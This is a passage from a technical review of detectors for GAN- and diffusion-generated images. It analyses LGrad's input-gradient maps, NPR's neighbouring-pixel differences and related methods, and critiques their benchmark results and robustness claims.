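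Adebayo and colleagues also consider a network with one three-by-three filter, a ReLU and a summed output. Nine units cover each pixel away from the border, and the pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine are active, so it can take at most 512 values. Within a uniform region, the pattern of active units is the same throughout, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the gradient map. They suggest that a similar principle may apply to stacked layers. For networks made only of convolutions and ReLUs, it holds at any depth, in the sense that the network is linear for a given set of active units, so that set determines the gradient.

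A gradient map from a real network therefore depends on the network's learned weights, which are the same for every image, and on the set of active units, which varies from image to image. According to *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), people usually interpret such maps by treating the network as approximately linear and the map as a picture of its weights. Evidence that an image is fake can come only from the active units.

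The part of the gradient maps that real and fake images share can have its own texture. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* found checkerboards in discriminators' gradients, and they can also appear in the maps of any transformation model whose layers skip positions. Checkerboards shared by real and fake images can't separate the two, but they may make the maps look full of artefacts to a person.

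Tan and colleagues attribute the loss of content to the pooling layers, which shrink feature maps inside the network. Pooling may contribute, but the two-pixel network has no pooling and still loses brightness and contrast. They also rely on pictures of the gradient maps, in which most of the scene is missing and some faint texture remains. A second set of pictures marks the regions that most influenced the classifier. These regions lay over the face in real photographs and in the background in most generated images. Tan and colleagues conclude from this that the gradient maps hold high-level features, not low-level ones such as texture.

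That conclusion doesn't follow, because where the evidence appears doesn't show what kind of evidence it is. A fine pixel pattern could be clearest in a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues also warn against judging gradient maps by eye, since an edge detector, which involves no training, produced pictures strikingly similar to those of some popular explanation methods. For a firmer test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. Several methods gave almost the same map, but the plain input gradient, which LGrad uses, changed substantially. So the choice of transformation model ought to matter.

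### Choosing the transformation model

Tan and colleagues tested that directly on faces. They trained classifiers on 25,000 CelebA-HQ photographs and 25,000 ProGAN fakes, then tested on fakes from ProGAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. One transformation model was a ProGAN discriminator with random weights. The table gives accuracy, with average precision in brackets, both in percent:

| Input to the classifier | ProGAN | StyleGAN | StyleGAN2 |
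|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 99.6 (100.0) | 76.8 (98.9) | 64.2 (96.2) |
| Gradients, random ProGAN discriminator | 91.4 (97.3) | 57.4 (66.3) | 52.4 (56.9) |
| Gradients, VGG16 | 96.9 (99.8) | 79.6 (96.3) | 68.2 (91.6) |
| Gradients, ProGAN discriminator (bridges) | 96.4 (99.5) | 84.8 (95.0) | 81.9 (93.6) |
| Gradients, ProGAN discriminator (bedrooms) | 98.8 (100.0) | 98.4 (99.9) | 96.5 (99.6) |
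| Gradients, CLIP | 99.5 (100.0) | 99.4 (100.0) | 99.2 (100.0) |

A detector using gradients from a random network could still recognise images from ProGAN, which supplied the training fakes. On the two unseen GANs, it performed close to chance and much worse than a detector using the plain image. The benefit therefore comes from what the transformation model has learned, not from taking a gradient in itself.

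The improvement is smaller in average precision. The classifier given plain images ranked StyleGAN2's fakes above real photographs almost perfectly, with an average precision of 96.2%, but its accuracy was 64.2%. Most of its errors came from a badly placed cut-off. The bedroom discriminator's gradients raised average precision by 3.4 points and accuracy by 32.3, so their main benefit here was that the cut-off learned on ProGAN also worked for StyleGAN2. VGG16's gradients raised accuracy by a few points and lowered average precision.

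In the main experiments, Tan and colleagues trained the classifier only on ProGAN horses and tested it on eight sets of images. These were the ForenSynths images of five GANs and DeepFakes, along with ProGAN and StyleGAN2. They compared 12 transformation models. The last column averages accuracy over the five test sets outside the ProGAN and StyleGAN families (BigGAN, CycleGAN, StarGAN, GauGAN and DeepFakes) to show how much the results depend on those two families.

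| Transformation model | What it had learned to do | Mean accuracy, all eight (%) | Mean accuracy, other five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN discriminator | Judge bedrooms | 86.3 | 80.3 |
| StyleGAN2 discriminator | Judge churches | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| ProGAN discriminator | Judge bedrooms | 80.9 | 76.5 |
| StyleGAN discriminator | Judge cats | 79.9 | 76.2 |
| Idinvert | Find the GAN input that reproduces a picture | 79.4 | 79.0 |
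| ProGAN discriminator | Judge bridges | 78.6 | 71.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Match pictures and captions | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| VGG16 | Recognise objects | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Recognise objects | 73.4 | 67.3 |
| DeepLabV3 | Outline objects | 67.6 | 63.9 |
| InceptionV3 | Recognise objects | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| ViT | Recognise objects | 51.5 | 51.4 |

All five discriminators did better than the general-purpose networks. The classifier scored 51.2% even for ProGAN when it used maps from ViT, a transformer that works on square patches instead of sliding filters over the image. Tan and colleagues don't explain why ViT did so badly.

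CLIP was the best transformation model on faces but came seventh here, so one test is not enough to choose a model. Tan and colleagues also trained on ProGAN horses and tested on ProGAN images from all 20 categories. CLIP's gradients averaged 87.8%, against 98.2% for the bedroom discriminator and 97.9% for the bridge discriminator. The averages include horses, the training category, but leaving them out lowers the bedroom figure by only 0.1 points. The ProGAN discriminators may have done better because they were trained on ProGAN images, though none of the 20 categories is bedrooms or bridges.

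The same kind of overlap affects the best result. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, which introduced ForenSynths, reports that the dataset's StyleGAN images come from the officially released models for bedrooms, cats and cars, and that the real images come from each model's training data. Tan and colleagues also took their bedroom discriminator from the official release. That discriminator had therefore trained against the generator that made the test set's StyleGAN bedrooms, and on the collection that supplied the real ones. The ResNet-50 never trained on a StyleGAN image, but the discriminator that shapes its input did, so StyleGAN is not a fully unseen generator in this test.

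It is hard to tell how much the overlap helped. Replacing ProGAN's bedroom discriminator with StyleGAN's raised accuracy by 13.4 points on StyleGAN and 10.5 on StyleGAN2, compared with an average of only 3.7 on the five other sets. But overlap alone is evidently not enough, because StyleGAN's cat discriminator overlaps with the test set in the same way and scored only 83.4% on StyleGAN, 12.6 points below the bedroom discriminator.

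Tan and colleagues describe LGrad as turning a problem that depends on data into one that depends on the transformation model, which someone then has to choose. They reported the classifier from the last round of training, which avoids the selection that probably inflated Gram-Net's results, but they compared the 12 transformation models on the test sets and used the best one for their main result. The five discriminators average 81.6%, which is a fairer estimate of what a user would get by picking one without seeing the test results. Even two StyleGAN discriminators trained on different subjects differ by 6.4 points, and the paper gives one score per setting with no measure of spread.

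### Results on unseen generators

The abstract's gain of 11.4% is a difference of 11.4 percentage points between LGrad's mean accuracy and that of FrePGAN, the detector by Jeong and colleagues that hides frequency patterns. Both had one category of training images. Here are accuracies in percent with one and with four categories, together with those of the frequency network of Frank and colleagues:

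| Test set | FrePGAN, one category | LGrad, one category | FrePGAN, four categories | Frank and colleagues, four categories | LGrad, four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 95.5 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 90.3 | 99.9 |
| StyleGAN | 80.6 | 96.0 | 80.7 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | 77.4 | 93.8 | 84.1 | 73.1 | 96.0 |
| BigGAN | 63.5 | 79.5 | 69.2 | 88.7 | 82.9 |
| CycleGAN | 59.4 | 84.7 | 71.1 | 75.5 | 85.3 |
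| StarGAN | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| GauGAN | 53.0 | 70.9 | 60.3 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| DeepFakes | 70.4 | 66.7 | 70.9 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Mean | 74.9 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 86.1 |

With four training categories, LGrad's gain over FrePGAN falls to 6.7 points. LGrad hardly changed as the training data grew, while competing detectors improved. Frank and colleagues' network rose from 65.7% with one category to 78.9% with four, and the pixel-based ResNet of Wang and colleagues rose from 52.5% to 67.1%. LGrad's strength is that it needs little variety in its training images. In a comparison from a later paper by Tan's group, with both detectors trained on all 20 ProGAN categories, LGrad led the pixel-based ResNet by only about two points on seven GANs.

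The overlap with StyleGAN doesn't explain LGrad's lead over FrePGAN. On the five sets outside the ProGAN and StyleGAN families, LGrad was ahead by 11.1 points with one training category and 5.4 with four. But with four categories, LGrad averaged 79.6% on those sets, against 78.7% for Frank and colleagues' network. With that much training data, most of LGrad's advantage over the best frequency detector comes from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, where the overlap matters most.

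Tan and colleagues also varied the number of training images, using one category for every set except the largest, which had two. Mean accuracy was 75.9% with 4,000 images, 82.2% with 9,000, 84.2% with 18,000, 86.3% with 36,000 and 86.2% with 72,000. They point out that LGrad trained on 4,000 images beats FrePGAN trained on 36,000; the margin is one point. With 4,000 images, LGrad reached 88.9% on StyleGAN but only 59.1% on BigGAN and 58.7% on CycleGAN. Detecting images from GANs that differ greatly from ProGAN takes more training data than detecting images from its close relatives.

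A gradient map looks like an image with the smooth parts removed, so Tan and colleagues also trained the same classifier on only the high-frequency component of each image. This baseline averaged 75.1% with one category, 11.2 points below LGrad, and they conclude that gradients differ from high-frequency information.

This is convincing for the StyleGAN discriminator but much less so for other transformation models. CLIP's gradients scored only two points higher than the filter and VGG16's only one point higher, while those of an object-recognising ResNet-50 scored lower. The paper gives no details of the filter, and a different one might have scored higher or lower.

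### Where LGrad is weak

Tan and colleagues name GauGAN and DeepFakes as the exceptions to LGrad's lead, but LGrad also trailed on BigGAN in the four-category setting. Frank and colleagues' network scored 5.8 points higher, and BiHPF, which amplifies frequency traces with two high-pass filters, scored 2 points higher.

GauGAN turns a map of labelled regions, such as sky and grass, into a picture. LGrad's accuracy on GauGAN images, around 71% to 74%, was at least competitive with earlier detectors, but its ability to rank fakes above real images was not. Its average precision with four categories was 79.3%, compared with 92.2% for the pixel-based ResNet, which was trained on the same kind of fakes.

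The ResNet was trained with random blur and JPEG compression, while Tan and colleagues mention only random cropping. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, training on all 20 ProGAN categories without blur or compression gave an average precision of 67.0% on GauGAN and 72.2% on BigGAN. Applying each to half the training images raised these scores to 98.1% and 88.2%. LGrad's weakness on GauGAN may therefore come partly from its training recipe rather than its use of gradients, but Tan and colleagues didn't try blur and compression, so we can't tell from the published tests.

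LGrad's score on DeepFakes fell as training categories were added, from 66.7% with one to 60.6% with two and 58.0% with four. Tan and colleagues say LGrad failed because DeepFakes is not a GAN and learned by minimising pixel and structure errors, without a discriminator. The DeepFakes images also went through more processing than the other images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a face and rebuilds it, produced the swapped face, software blended it into a real video frame, and the video was compressed.

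The fact that DeepFakes is not a GAN can't fully explain the result. The pixel-based ResNet trained without blur or compression had an average precision of 98.2% on DeepFakes, even though it was also trained only on ProGAN. So the pixels must contain evidence that separates these images from the real frames, and a classifier can learn to use it from GAN images. The gradient maps seem to lose this evidence. That may not be a serious flaw, because the evidence may come more from how the videos were processed than from how the faces were made.

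### Edited images

To test robustness, Tan and colleagues followed the procedure of Frank and colleagues, which alters each test image with a probability of 50%. Blurring uses a filter three to nine pixels wide. Cropping removes 5% to 20% of the image along each axis and enlarges the rest to the original size. JPEG compression uses a random quality value between 10 (very heavy compression) and 75. Added noise has a variance between 5 and 20.

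Because about half the images stay untouched, the published means understate the damage. If the untouched half kept its clean accuracy of 86.3%, then for JPEG

$$69.5 = \tfrac{1}{2}(86.3) + \tfrac{1}{2}a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = 52.7$$

where a is the accuracy on the compressed half. The same calculation for the other alterations gives:

| Alteration | Published mean accuracy (%) | Implied accuracy on altered images (%) |
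|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | – |
| Cropping | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| Blur | 78.5 | 70.7 |
| JPEG compression | 69.5 | 52.7 |
| Noise | 69.1 | 51.9 |

LGrad is thus close to chance on images with JPEG compression in this range or with added noise. This includes images from ProGAN, the generator it was trained on, where the published accuracy of 76.2% implies about 53% on the compressed half. Tan and colleagues call the detector robust to cropping and blur. The claim is fair for cropping, but accuracy falls from 86% to about 71% on blurred images, which is hard to call robust.

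The "combined" test has a mean of 75.9%, higher than the scores for JPEG or noise alone. Each image in this test appears to have received at most one alteration, since a score this high would be odd if images received several in turn. The combined mean is also close to the average of the four separate means, 75.5%, and the scores for individual generators match such averages closely, for instance 83.5% against 83.6% for StyleGAN. The experiment therefore doesn't appear to cover the harder case of a picture that someone has cropped, shrunk and recompressed before posting it.

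Tan and colleagues suggest that JPEG and noise disturb the transformation model, so that its gradients no longer suit the classifier. The two-pixel network shows one way this could happen. For the pixels (100, 99), the unit is active and the gradient is (1, −1). Adding 2 to the second pixel switches the unit off, and the gradient becomes (0, 0). This change of two brightness levels is invisible to the eye, but it alters the gradient map as much as any change could. The output moves only from 1 to 0, and a classifier that received the pixels would get almost the same input as before.

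These switches are most likely where neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, as in sky, walls or smooth skin. JPEG compression and noise slightly change nearly every pixel, so they could flip many units across an image. ProGAN's discriminator uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.2 instead of setting them to 0, so the jump is smaller but still present.

Training on altered images might recover some of the loss, as it did for Frank and colleagues' frequency classifier. Tan and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they test their own proposal to make the transformation model more robust. They also claim that nobody could effectively tailor fakes to evade LGrad, because an attacker wouldn't know which of many possible networks was used as the transformation model. They report no experiment on this, and LGrad would lose that protection once an attacker learned which network it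 used.

### Whether the gradient is necessary

A follow-up by the same lead author complicates the explanation that LGrad works by removing content. In *Data-Independent Operator*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the transformation model with a single fixed layer in front of a ResNet-50. They tried ordinary edge filters, the first layers of several pretrained networks, and untrained convolutions with random weights.

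The best version used 64 random filters, each one pixel wide. Trained on four ProGAN categories, it averaged 86.4% accuracy on the same eight test sets, compared with 86.1% for LGrad. The paper concludes that the layer needs no prior knowledge. LGrad with a random network had been close to chance on unseen GANs, so random filters behave very differently from the gradients of a random network.

A filter one pixel wide doesn't combine neighbouring pixels. Each of its outputs is a random mixture of the red, green and blue values at one position, and from 64 such mixtures one could work out the original three values. The layer therefore removes nothing from the picture, so hiding the content can't explain why it raised the accuracy of a plain ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 86.4%. The gain may instead come from the changes to the ResNet, since its first layer had to accept 64 inputs in place of three,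 which probably meant replacing weights trained to recognise objects.

The plain ResNet-50 scored 76.2%, while the pixel-based ResNet in LGrad's comparison scored 67.1% with the same four categories, so differences in training recipe between two ordinary classifiers made a difference of about nine points. LGrad's gain is about ten points over the better-trained classifier and about nineteen over the other.

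LGrad and the random layer tied at 86% overall but differed widely on individual test sets, and the tie depends on choosing the best of 15 random layers, whose means ranged from 73.4% to 86.4%. On the seven GANs, LGrad averaged 90.1% and the random layer 87.0%, with the widest gap on BigGAN (82.9% against 73.3%). The random layer caught up on DeepFakes, where it scored 82.6% against LGrad's 58.0%. LGrad also ranked images slightly better overall, with an average precision of 91.5% against 89.7%. A good discriminator's gradients do seem to help on GAN images, but the gain is modest given the computation needed to run a second network forwards and backwards for every picture. *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network*, from the same lead author's group, drops the transformation model and computes differences between neighbouring pixels directly.

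## Detectors that read differences between neighbouring pixels

After LGrad, Tan's group built NPR (neighbouring pixel relationships), which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. It works on image gradients, so its classifier is the only network it needs. NPR looks for traces of upsampling inside blocks of four pixels. Earlier detectors looked for these traces in the spectrum of the whole image, where FrePGAN's developers found that the pattern varies from one GAN to another.

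### From a block of pixels to a difference map

NPR cuts each colour channel into blocks of two by two pixels. It then subtracts the top-left pixel of each block, w₁, from all four pixels in the block:

$$\hat{w}_i = w_i - w_1, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a block whose top row is 0.93 and 1.01 and whose bottom row is 0.89 and 0.91. Subtracting 0.93 gives 0.00 and 0.08 in the top row, and −0.04 and −0.02 in the bottom row. The difference map has the same size as the image, and a quarter of its values are always zero.

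Adding the same amount to all four pixels doesn't change the result, so the map contains no information about a block's overall brightness. Doubling the contrast doubles every difference, but it didn't change the gradient of the two-pixel network in the LGrad section.

The same map can be produced by keeping only the top-left pixel of every block, enlarging this small picture by nearest-neighbour copying, and subtracting the result from the original. The map therefore measures how far an image departs from a nearest-neighbour enlargement. If a generator's last step were nearest-neighbour upsampling, the maps of its images would be zero everywhere.

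The classifier is a network of convolutions and ResNet blocks with 1.44 million weights, about a sixteenth as many as the ResNet-50 in LGrad. Tan and colleagues trained it on the usual four ProGAN categories.

### Why later convolutions need not erase the trace

Generators apply further convolutions after upsampling, so the copied values change before they reach the finished image. Tan and colleagues give three reasons why the relation between these values should survive. The values in an upsampled block are closely related, the weights of the later convolutions are fixed once training ends, and a convolution applies the same weights at every position. Every block therefore goes through the same processing.

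In the upsampling section, for example, smoothing with [1, 2, 1] turned the row [3, 3, 7, 7] into [3, 4, 6, 7]. NPR computes a difference of 1 within each pair and never computes the step of 2 between the pairs. If someone crops one pixel from the left, 4 and 6 fall into the same block and the difference is 2. The map therefore depends on whether NPR's blocks line up with the generator's grid, and the classifier has to handle both cases. It also can't rely on any single block, because smooth areas of photographs have small differences too.

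The argument shows that some relation survives, but that relation may differ between generators. Tan and colleagues trained on ProGAN, which uses nearest-neighbour upsampling, and found that the detector also worked on generators that use other methods, such as bilinear upsampling. They suggest that it generalises because the differences are local and relative, and because NPR is computed from the finished image, not the feature maps. The scores on StyleGAN (96.3%) and StyleGAN2 (97.3%) support the finding, but those GANs differ from ProGAN in many ways. Retraining one generator with different upsampling layers, as Zhang and colleagues did with CycleGAN, would test the explanation better.

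*EviDet* (2026) argues that NPR's fixed two-by-two pattern limits it to one form and one scale of trace, so it performs worse when a generator changes its upsampling method or processes the image more heavily afterwards. EviDet shrinks an image to 60%, 75% and 90% of its size, restores it to full size each time, and averages the changes in fine detail over the three scales.

Upsampling may not be the only cause either. In *Improving Synthetic Image Detection Towards Generalization*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out that upsampling and convolution both compute weighted averages over small neighbourhoods, which makes adjacent pixels more alike. When they rebuilt a photograph with Stable Diffusion 1.4, keeping its content roughly the same, the rebuilt version had stronger local correlations. Shrinking both pictures, which averages neighbouring pixels, weakened this difference. They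 therefore recommend cropping images to the size a classifier needs instead of resizing them as usual.

### Results on 28 generators

The test covered 28 generators in five collections. Here are the accuracies in percent, with average precision in brackets, from the preprint by Tan and colleagues:

| Collection | Test sets | LGrad | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForenSynths | 8 | 86.1 (91.5) | 92.5 (96.1) |
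| Nine further GANs | 9 | 68.6 (80.8) | 93.2 (96.6) |
| DiffusionForensics | 8 | 88.2 (98.5) | 95.3 (99.8) |
| Diffusion set of Ojha and colleagues | 8 | 90.9 (97.2) | 95.2 (97.4) |
| Tan and colleagues' own diffusion set | 5 | 64.2 (74.3) | 80.1 (84.8) |
| Mean accuracy over all test sets | 38 | 80.5 | 92.2 |

The overall mean is an average over 38 test sets from 28 generators. Latent diffusion counts four times and ADM, another diffusion model, three times. The 11.6-point gain in the preprint is NPR's lead over Patchfor (80.6%), a classifier that works on small patches of an image. The gain is 12.8 points in the published version's abstract, so some of the final scores probably differ from the preprint's.

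LGrad's largest gap to NPR, almost 25 points, was on the nine further GANs. It scored 50.3% on CramerGAN, 54.8% on STGAN and 57.5% on MMDGAN, while NPR scored at least 98% on all three. LGrad's average precision on these three was between 54% and 68%, so a better cut-off would not have fixed its accuracy. On AttGAN, its accuracy was 68.6% but its average precision was 93.8%, which suggests a badly placed cut-off. LGrad's good scores on ForenSynths were evidently a poor guide to its performance on other GANs.

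Patchfor averaged 90.1% on the same nine GANs without computing differences between pixels, so much of the advantage on those GANs may come from making the classifier rely on small regions. On the last diffusion set, however, Patchfor scored only 57.1%, well below NPR.

LGrad did much better on the first two diffusion collections than on unseen GANs. One possible reason is that many pictures in DiffusionForensics show bedrooms, and the best transformation model in the LGrad paper was a discriminator trained on bedrooms. LGrad scored 99.9% on images from the diffusion model DDPM in that collection, but 59.8% on DDPM images in Tan and colleagues' own set. The overlap in bedroom images can't be the full explanation, because LGrad also reached 90.9% on Ojha and colleagues' set, which has more varied subjects.

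Tan and colleagues made their own diffusion set because Ojha and colleagues had used only 100 or 200 denoising steps, so their images might lack clarity and realism. Tan's group used 1,000 steps and added Midjourney and DALL-E images collected from Discord. NPR scored about 15 points lower on this set, and LGrad about 25 points lower. Greater realism may explain the drops, but the subjects, the real photographs and possibly the file formats also changed.

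NPR didn't do best on every test set. On the ADM images of Ojha and colleagues, its accuracy was 75.8% and its average precision 81.0%, while LGrad had 86.6% and 100.0%. NPR and LGrad were about equally accurate on S3GAN, at 79.0% and 78.5%.

### What the choice of block shows

Tan and colleagues also varied the size of the block and the value that NPR subtracts. They trained every version on the four ProGAN categories and tested it on ForenSynths. The table shows mean accuracy in percent:

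| Value subtracted | Blocks of 2 × 2 | Blocks of 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 92.5 | 89.4 |
| Second pixel | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| Third pixel | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| Fourth pixel | 91.4 | 89.6 |
| Average of the block | 88.3 | 87.1 |
| Largest value in the block | 90.9 | 90.5 |

They conclude that two-by-two blocks work better than three-by-three blocks, probably because most generators double the size of their feature maps. The evidence for this is weak, since the six two-by-two versions average 90.3% and the six three-by-three versions average 89.3%.

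The scores in the first column vary by five points, although all six versions contain exactly the same information. Subtraction is enough to recover the differences to the first pixel from the differences to the second pixel, the average or the largest value. The spread must come from how easily the classifier learns from each arrangement, or from chance in training. A one-point gap between block sizes could have the same causes.

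The better block size differed between generators. On CycleGAN, every two-by-two version (89.3% to 95.0%) beat every three-by-three version (81.7% to 88.0%), but on DeepFakes the larger blocks were usually better. The difference might come from the generator or from later processing of its images.

The published detector uses whichever of these 12 versions scored best on the test set, which probably inflates its 92.5% on ForenSynths somewhat. The other four collections were not used in this comparison, so their scores are better evidence.

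Later work gives stronger support for small neighbourhoods. *FerretNet* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each pixel with its difference from the median of the surrounding pixels. It takes the median in a window that slides across the image, so there is no fixed grid to line up. Averaged over four test collections, accuracy was 97.1% with windows three pixels wide, 93.9% with five and 82.8% with seven. Three-pixel windows were also best with the average, largest or smallest neighbouring value in place of the median.

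Their experiments also separate the effect of the differences from that of the classifier. Switching from plain images to median differences raised a ResNet-50 from 75.0% to 81.1%, a slightly smaller network called Xception from 89.8% to 95.1%, and their own network, which has 1.1 million weights, from 86.9% to 97.1%. But their network did better on plain images than the ResNet-50 did on differences, so the choice of classifier matters at least as much as the switch to differences.

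### Colour gradients and LDR-Net

Other detectors compute image gradients without NPR's fixed blocks. *Detection of GAN generated image using color gradient representation* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses colour gradients, which measure how colour changes from one pixel to the next. If two neighbouring pixels have the RGB values (200, 100, 50) and (180, 110, 70), their brightness differs by only about 2, so a greyscale gradient would barely register the boundary. A colour gradient would register changes of −20 in red, +10 in green and +20 in blue.

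Li, Li and colleagues had already used differences in colour components in 2018. In *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025*, van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues (2026) conclude that colour features are generally informative, but cite evidence that they lose much of their value when images are compressed.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LDR-Net*, start from the observation that generators smooth their images too much. Their detector computes two maps from each image. The first, which they call local gradient autocorrelation, takes three steps:

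1. Two Sobel filters, each three pixels wide, measure how fast brightness changes horizontally (G_x) and vertically (G_y).
2. The detector combines the two into one strength per pixel, $G = \sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2 + \epsilon}$, where ε is a small constant.
3. It blurs G with a Gaussian filter to get A, and keeps the residual G − A.

If brightness jumps from 10 to 20 between two columns, G is 40 in the columns on either side of the jump and 0 elsewhere. Blurring with a standard deviation of one pixel lowers the 40 to about 25.6, so the residual is 14.4. If [1, 2, 1] smoothing first softens the jump to 10, 12.5, 17.5, 20, G peaks at 30 and the residual there is 7.8. An even slope leaves no residual. The map therefore shows how sharp the edges are, which is useful for finding excessive smoothing. It is not an autocorrelation in the usual sense, which would multiply values by other values a fixed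 distance away.

The second map, the local variation pattern, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours. It records a 1 for each neighbour darker than the centre pixel and a 0 for the others, regardless of the size of the difference. It then multiplies each value by a fixed random weight for that direction and adds the results. In a flat area every value is 0. Chen and colleagues expect generated images to have less varied patterns than photographs.

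A reduced ResNet classifies the two maps together. On ForenSynths, the first map alone gave 85.4% accuracy and the second 85.8%, both slightly below LGrad, while the two together gave 90.8%. Replacing the Sobel filters with Roberts filters, which compare diagonal neighbours in a two-by-two block, lowered the combined accuracy to 82.1%, so a small neighbourhood is evidently not enough by itself. Combining two differences into one strength also discards their signs, which NPR keeps.

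Chen and colleagues retrained NPR with its published code, which gives a useful check on both detectors. Accuracy in percent:

| Collection | NPR, preprint | NPR, retrained | LDR-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForenSynths | 92.5 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| DiffusionForensics | 95.3 | 93.8 | 96.0 |
| Diffusion set of Ojha and colleagues | 95.2 | 90.8 | 93.1 |
| Tan and colleagues' own diffusion set | 80.1 | 82.6 | 86.2 |

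Over the 29 test sets in these collections, LDR-Net averages 92.1%, about two points above the retrained NPR (90.2%) but almost level with the NPR scores in the preprint (91.9%). Retraining changed some individual scores much more, lowering NPR from 95.0% to 85.6% on CycleGAN and from 94.5% to 75.6% on DALL-E images in the set of Ojha and colleagues. Average precision on those DALL-E images was still 98.3%, so the retrained version ranked the images well but put the cut-off in the wrong place.

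LDR-Net did better than NPR on edited images from DiffusionForensics. It scored 92.0% to NPR's 86.4% on images with a blur seven pixels wide, and 93.8% to NPR's 86.6% on images at half size. NPR's high score at half size is surprising, because shrinking by half merges the pixels of each original block. A possible explanation is that a generator doubles its feature maps several times, and each doubling leaves traces. Those from the second-to-last doubling span four pixels in the original, so they would span two after shrinking.

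### Input gradients and pixel differences compared

LGrad and NPR both replace the picture with a map of changes, but LGrad needs a second network to compute its map. Li and colleagues report that LGrad has 48.61 million weights and uses 50.95 billion arithmetic operations per image, while NPR has 1.44 million weights and uses 2.30 billion operations, about a twentieth as many. Liang and colleagues measured NPR at 721 images per second on one RTX 4090 graphics card, which is fast enough for screening large collections.

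The pretrained network also makes LGrad's accuracy less predictable. Its mean accuracy on ForenSynths ranged from 51.5% to 86.3% depending on the transformation model, while the 12 versions of NPR ranged from 87.1% to 92.5%. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, since LGrad trained on one ProGAN category in that test and NPR on four. Still, NPR needs no pretrained network, so its users don't have to choose one or risk using one that was trained on images from the generator being tested, as LGrad's StyleGAN discriminator was.

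LGrad can in principle use more of the image than NPR. A pixel's input gradient depends on every active unit that the pixel can influence, and on filters that a discriminator learned while comparing photographs with fakes. An NPR value depends on only two pixels, so the classifier has to find any wider pattern. Access to more of the image didn't help LGrad on the nine further GANs, but it may explain LGrad's better result on the ADM images of Ojha and colleagues.

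Noise that switches units in the transformation model on or off changes LGrad's input abruptly, but a pixel difference changes only by the difference between the noise on its two pixels. NPR is still vulnerable to noise because the differences it relies on are small. In the smoothed row [3, 4, 6, 7], the pixels in each pair differ by 1, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every pixel gives that difference an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

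NPR would be easier to attack than LGrad because its subtraction is fixed and public, so a generator could train against it directly. With LGrad, Tan and colleagues counted on attackers not knowing the transformation model.

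## Tests on newer generators and degraded images

Gram-Net, LGrad and NPR were first evaluated with training data, test images and competitors chosen by their own developers. Since 2023, other groups have retrained these detectors on shared data and tested them on diffusion models and recent GANs. The detectors scored much lower than in the original tests, mostly because their accuracy on fake images fell. Several of these groups were also testing their own detector, so they had little reason to tune the older ones as carefully as the original developers did. The most useful comparison is therefore with an ordinary ResNet tested under the same conditions.

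### The first tests on diffusion models

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *GenImage*, paired 1.33 million ImageNet photographs with 1.35 million images from eight generators. BigGAN is the only GAN, and the other seven are diffusion models. In the main comparison, every detector trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone and then faced all eight generators. Accuracy in percent:

| Test fakes | ResNet-50 | Gram-Net |
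|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| Wukong | 98.2 | 98.9 |
| GLIDE | 61.9 | 54.6 |
| VQDM | 56.6 | 50.8 |
| Midjourney | 54.9 | 54.2 |
| ADM | 53.5 | 50.3 |
| BigGAN | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 69.9 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong have architectures much like the training generator's, and they raise both detectors' averages. On the other five generators, Gram-Net averaged 52.3% and ResNet-50 55.8%. Zhu and colleagues also trained each detector on eight different generators, one at a time. Over all 64 pairings of training and test generator, Gram-Net averaged 64.7% and ResNet-50 66.9%. Gram-Net normally builds on the smaller ResNet-18, so the comparison isn't perfectly even, but feature correlations gave no visible advantage on unfamiliar generators.

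Gram-Net did better on degraded images. The detectors again trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and only the test images were degraded. Some scores are close to 99%, so the test fakes presumably came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 too. The middle column shows the ResNet-50 of Wang and colleagues, which trains on randomly blurred and JPEG-compressed images.

| Alteration | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with blur and JPEG in training | Gram-Net |
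|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 96.2 | 50.0 | 98.8 |
| Shrunk to 64 pixels | 57.4 | 50.0 | 94.9 |
| JPEG, quality 65 | 51.9 | 97.3 | 68.8 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 51.2 | 97.3 | 53.4 |
| Blur, standard deviation 3 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 95.9 |
| Blur, standard deviation 5 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 81.6 |
| Mean | 70.6 | 78.3 | 82.2 |

The result at 64 pixels supports the Gram-Net paper's claim that the detector works well on shrunken images, at least when the generator was in its training data. When images were compressed at quality 30, Gram-Net performed close to chance. Part of that drop may have come from Gram-Net using file format as a shortcut, because GenImage's photographs are JPEG files and its fakes are not.

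### PatchCraft's 17 generators

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCraft*, trained Gram-Net and LGrad on the full ProGAN set of Wang and colleagues. Their test covers eight sets of GAN images and nine of diffusion images. Overall, Gram-Net averaged 68.4% and LGrad 75.1%, but these means combine two very different results. The next table averages the published scores for GANs and diffusion models separately, in percent:

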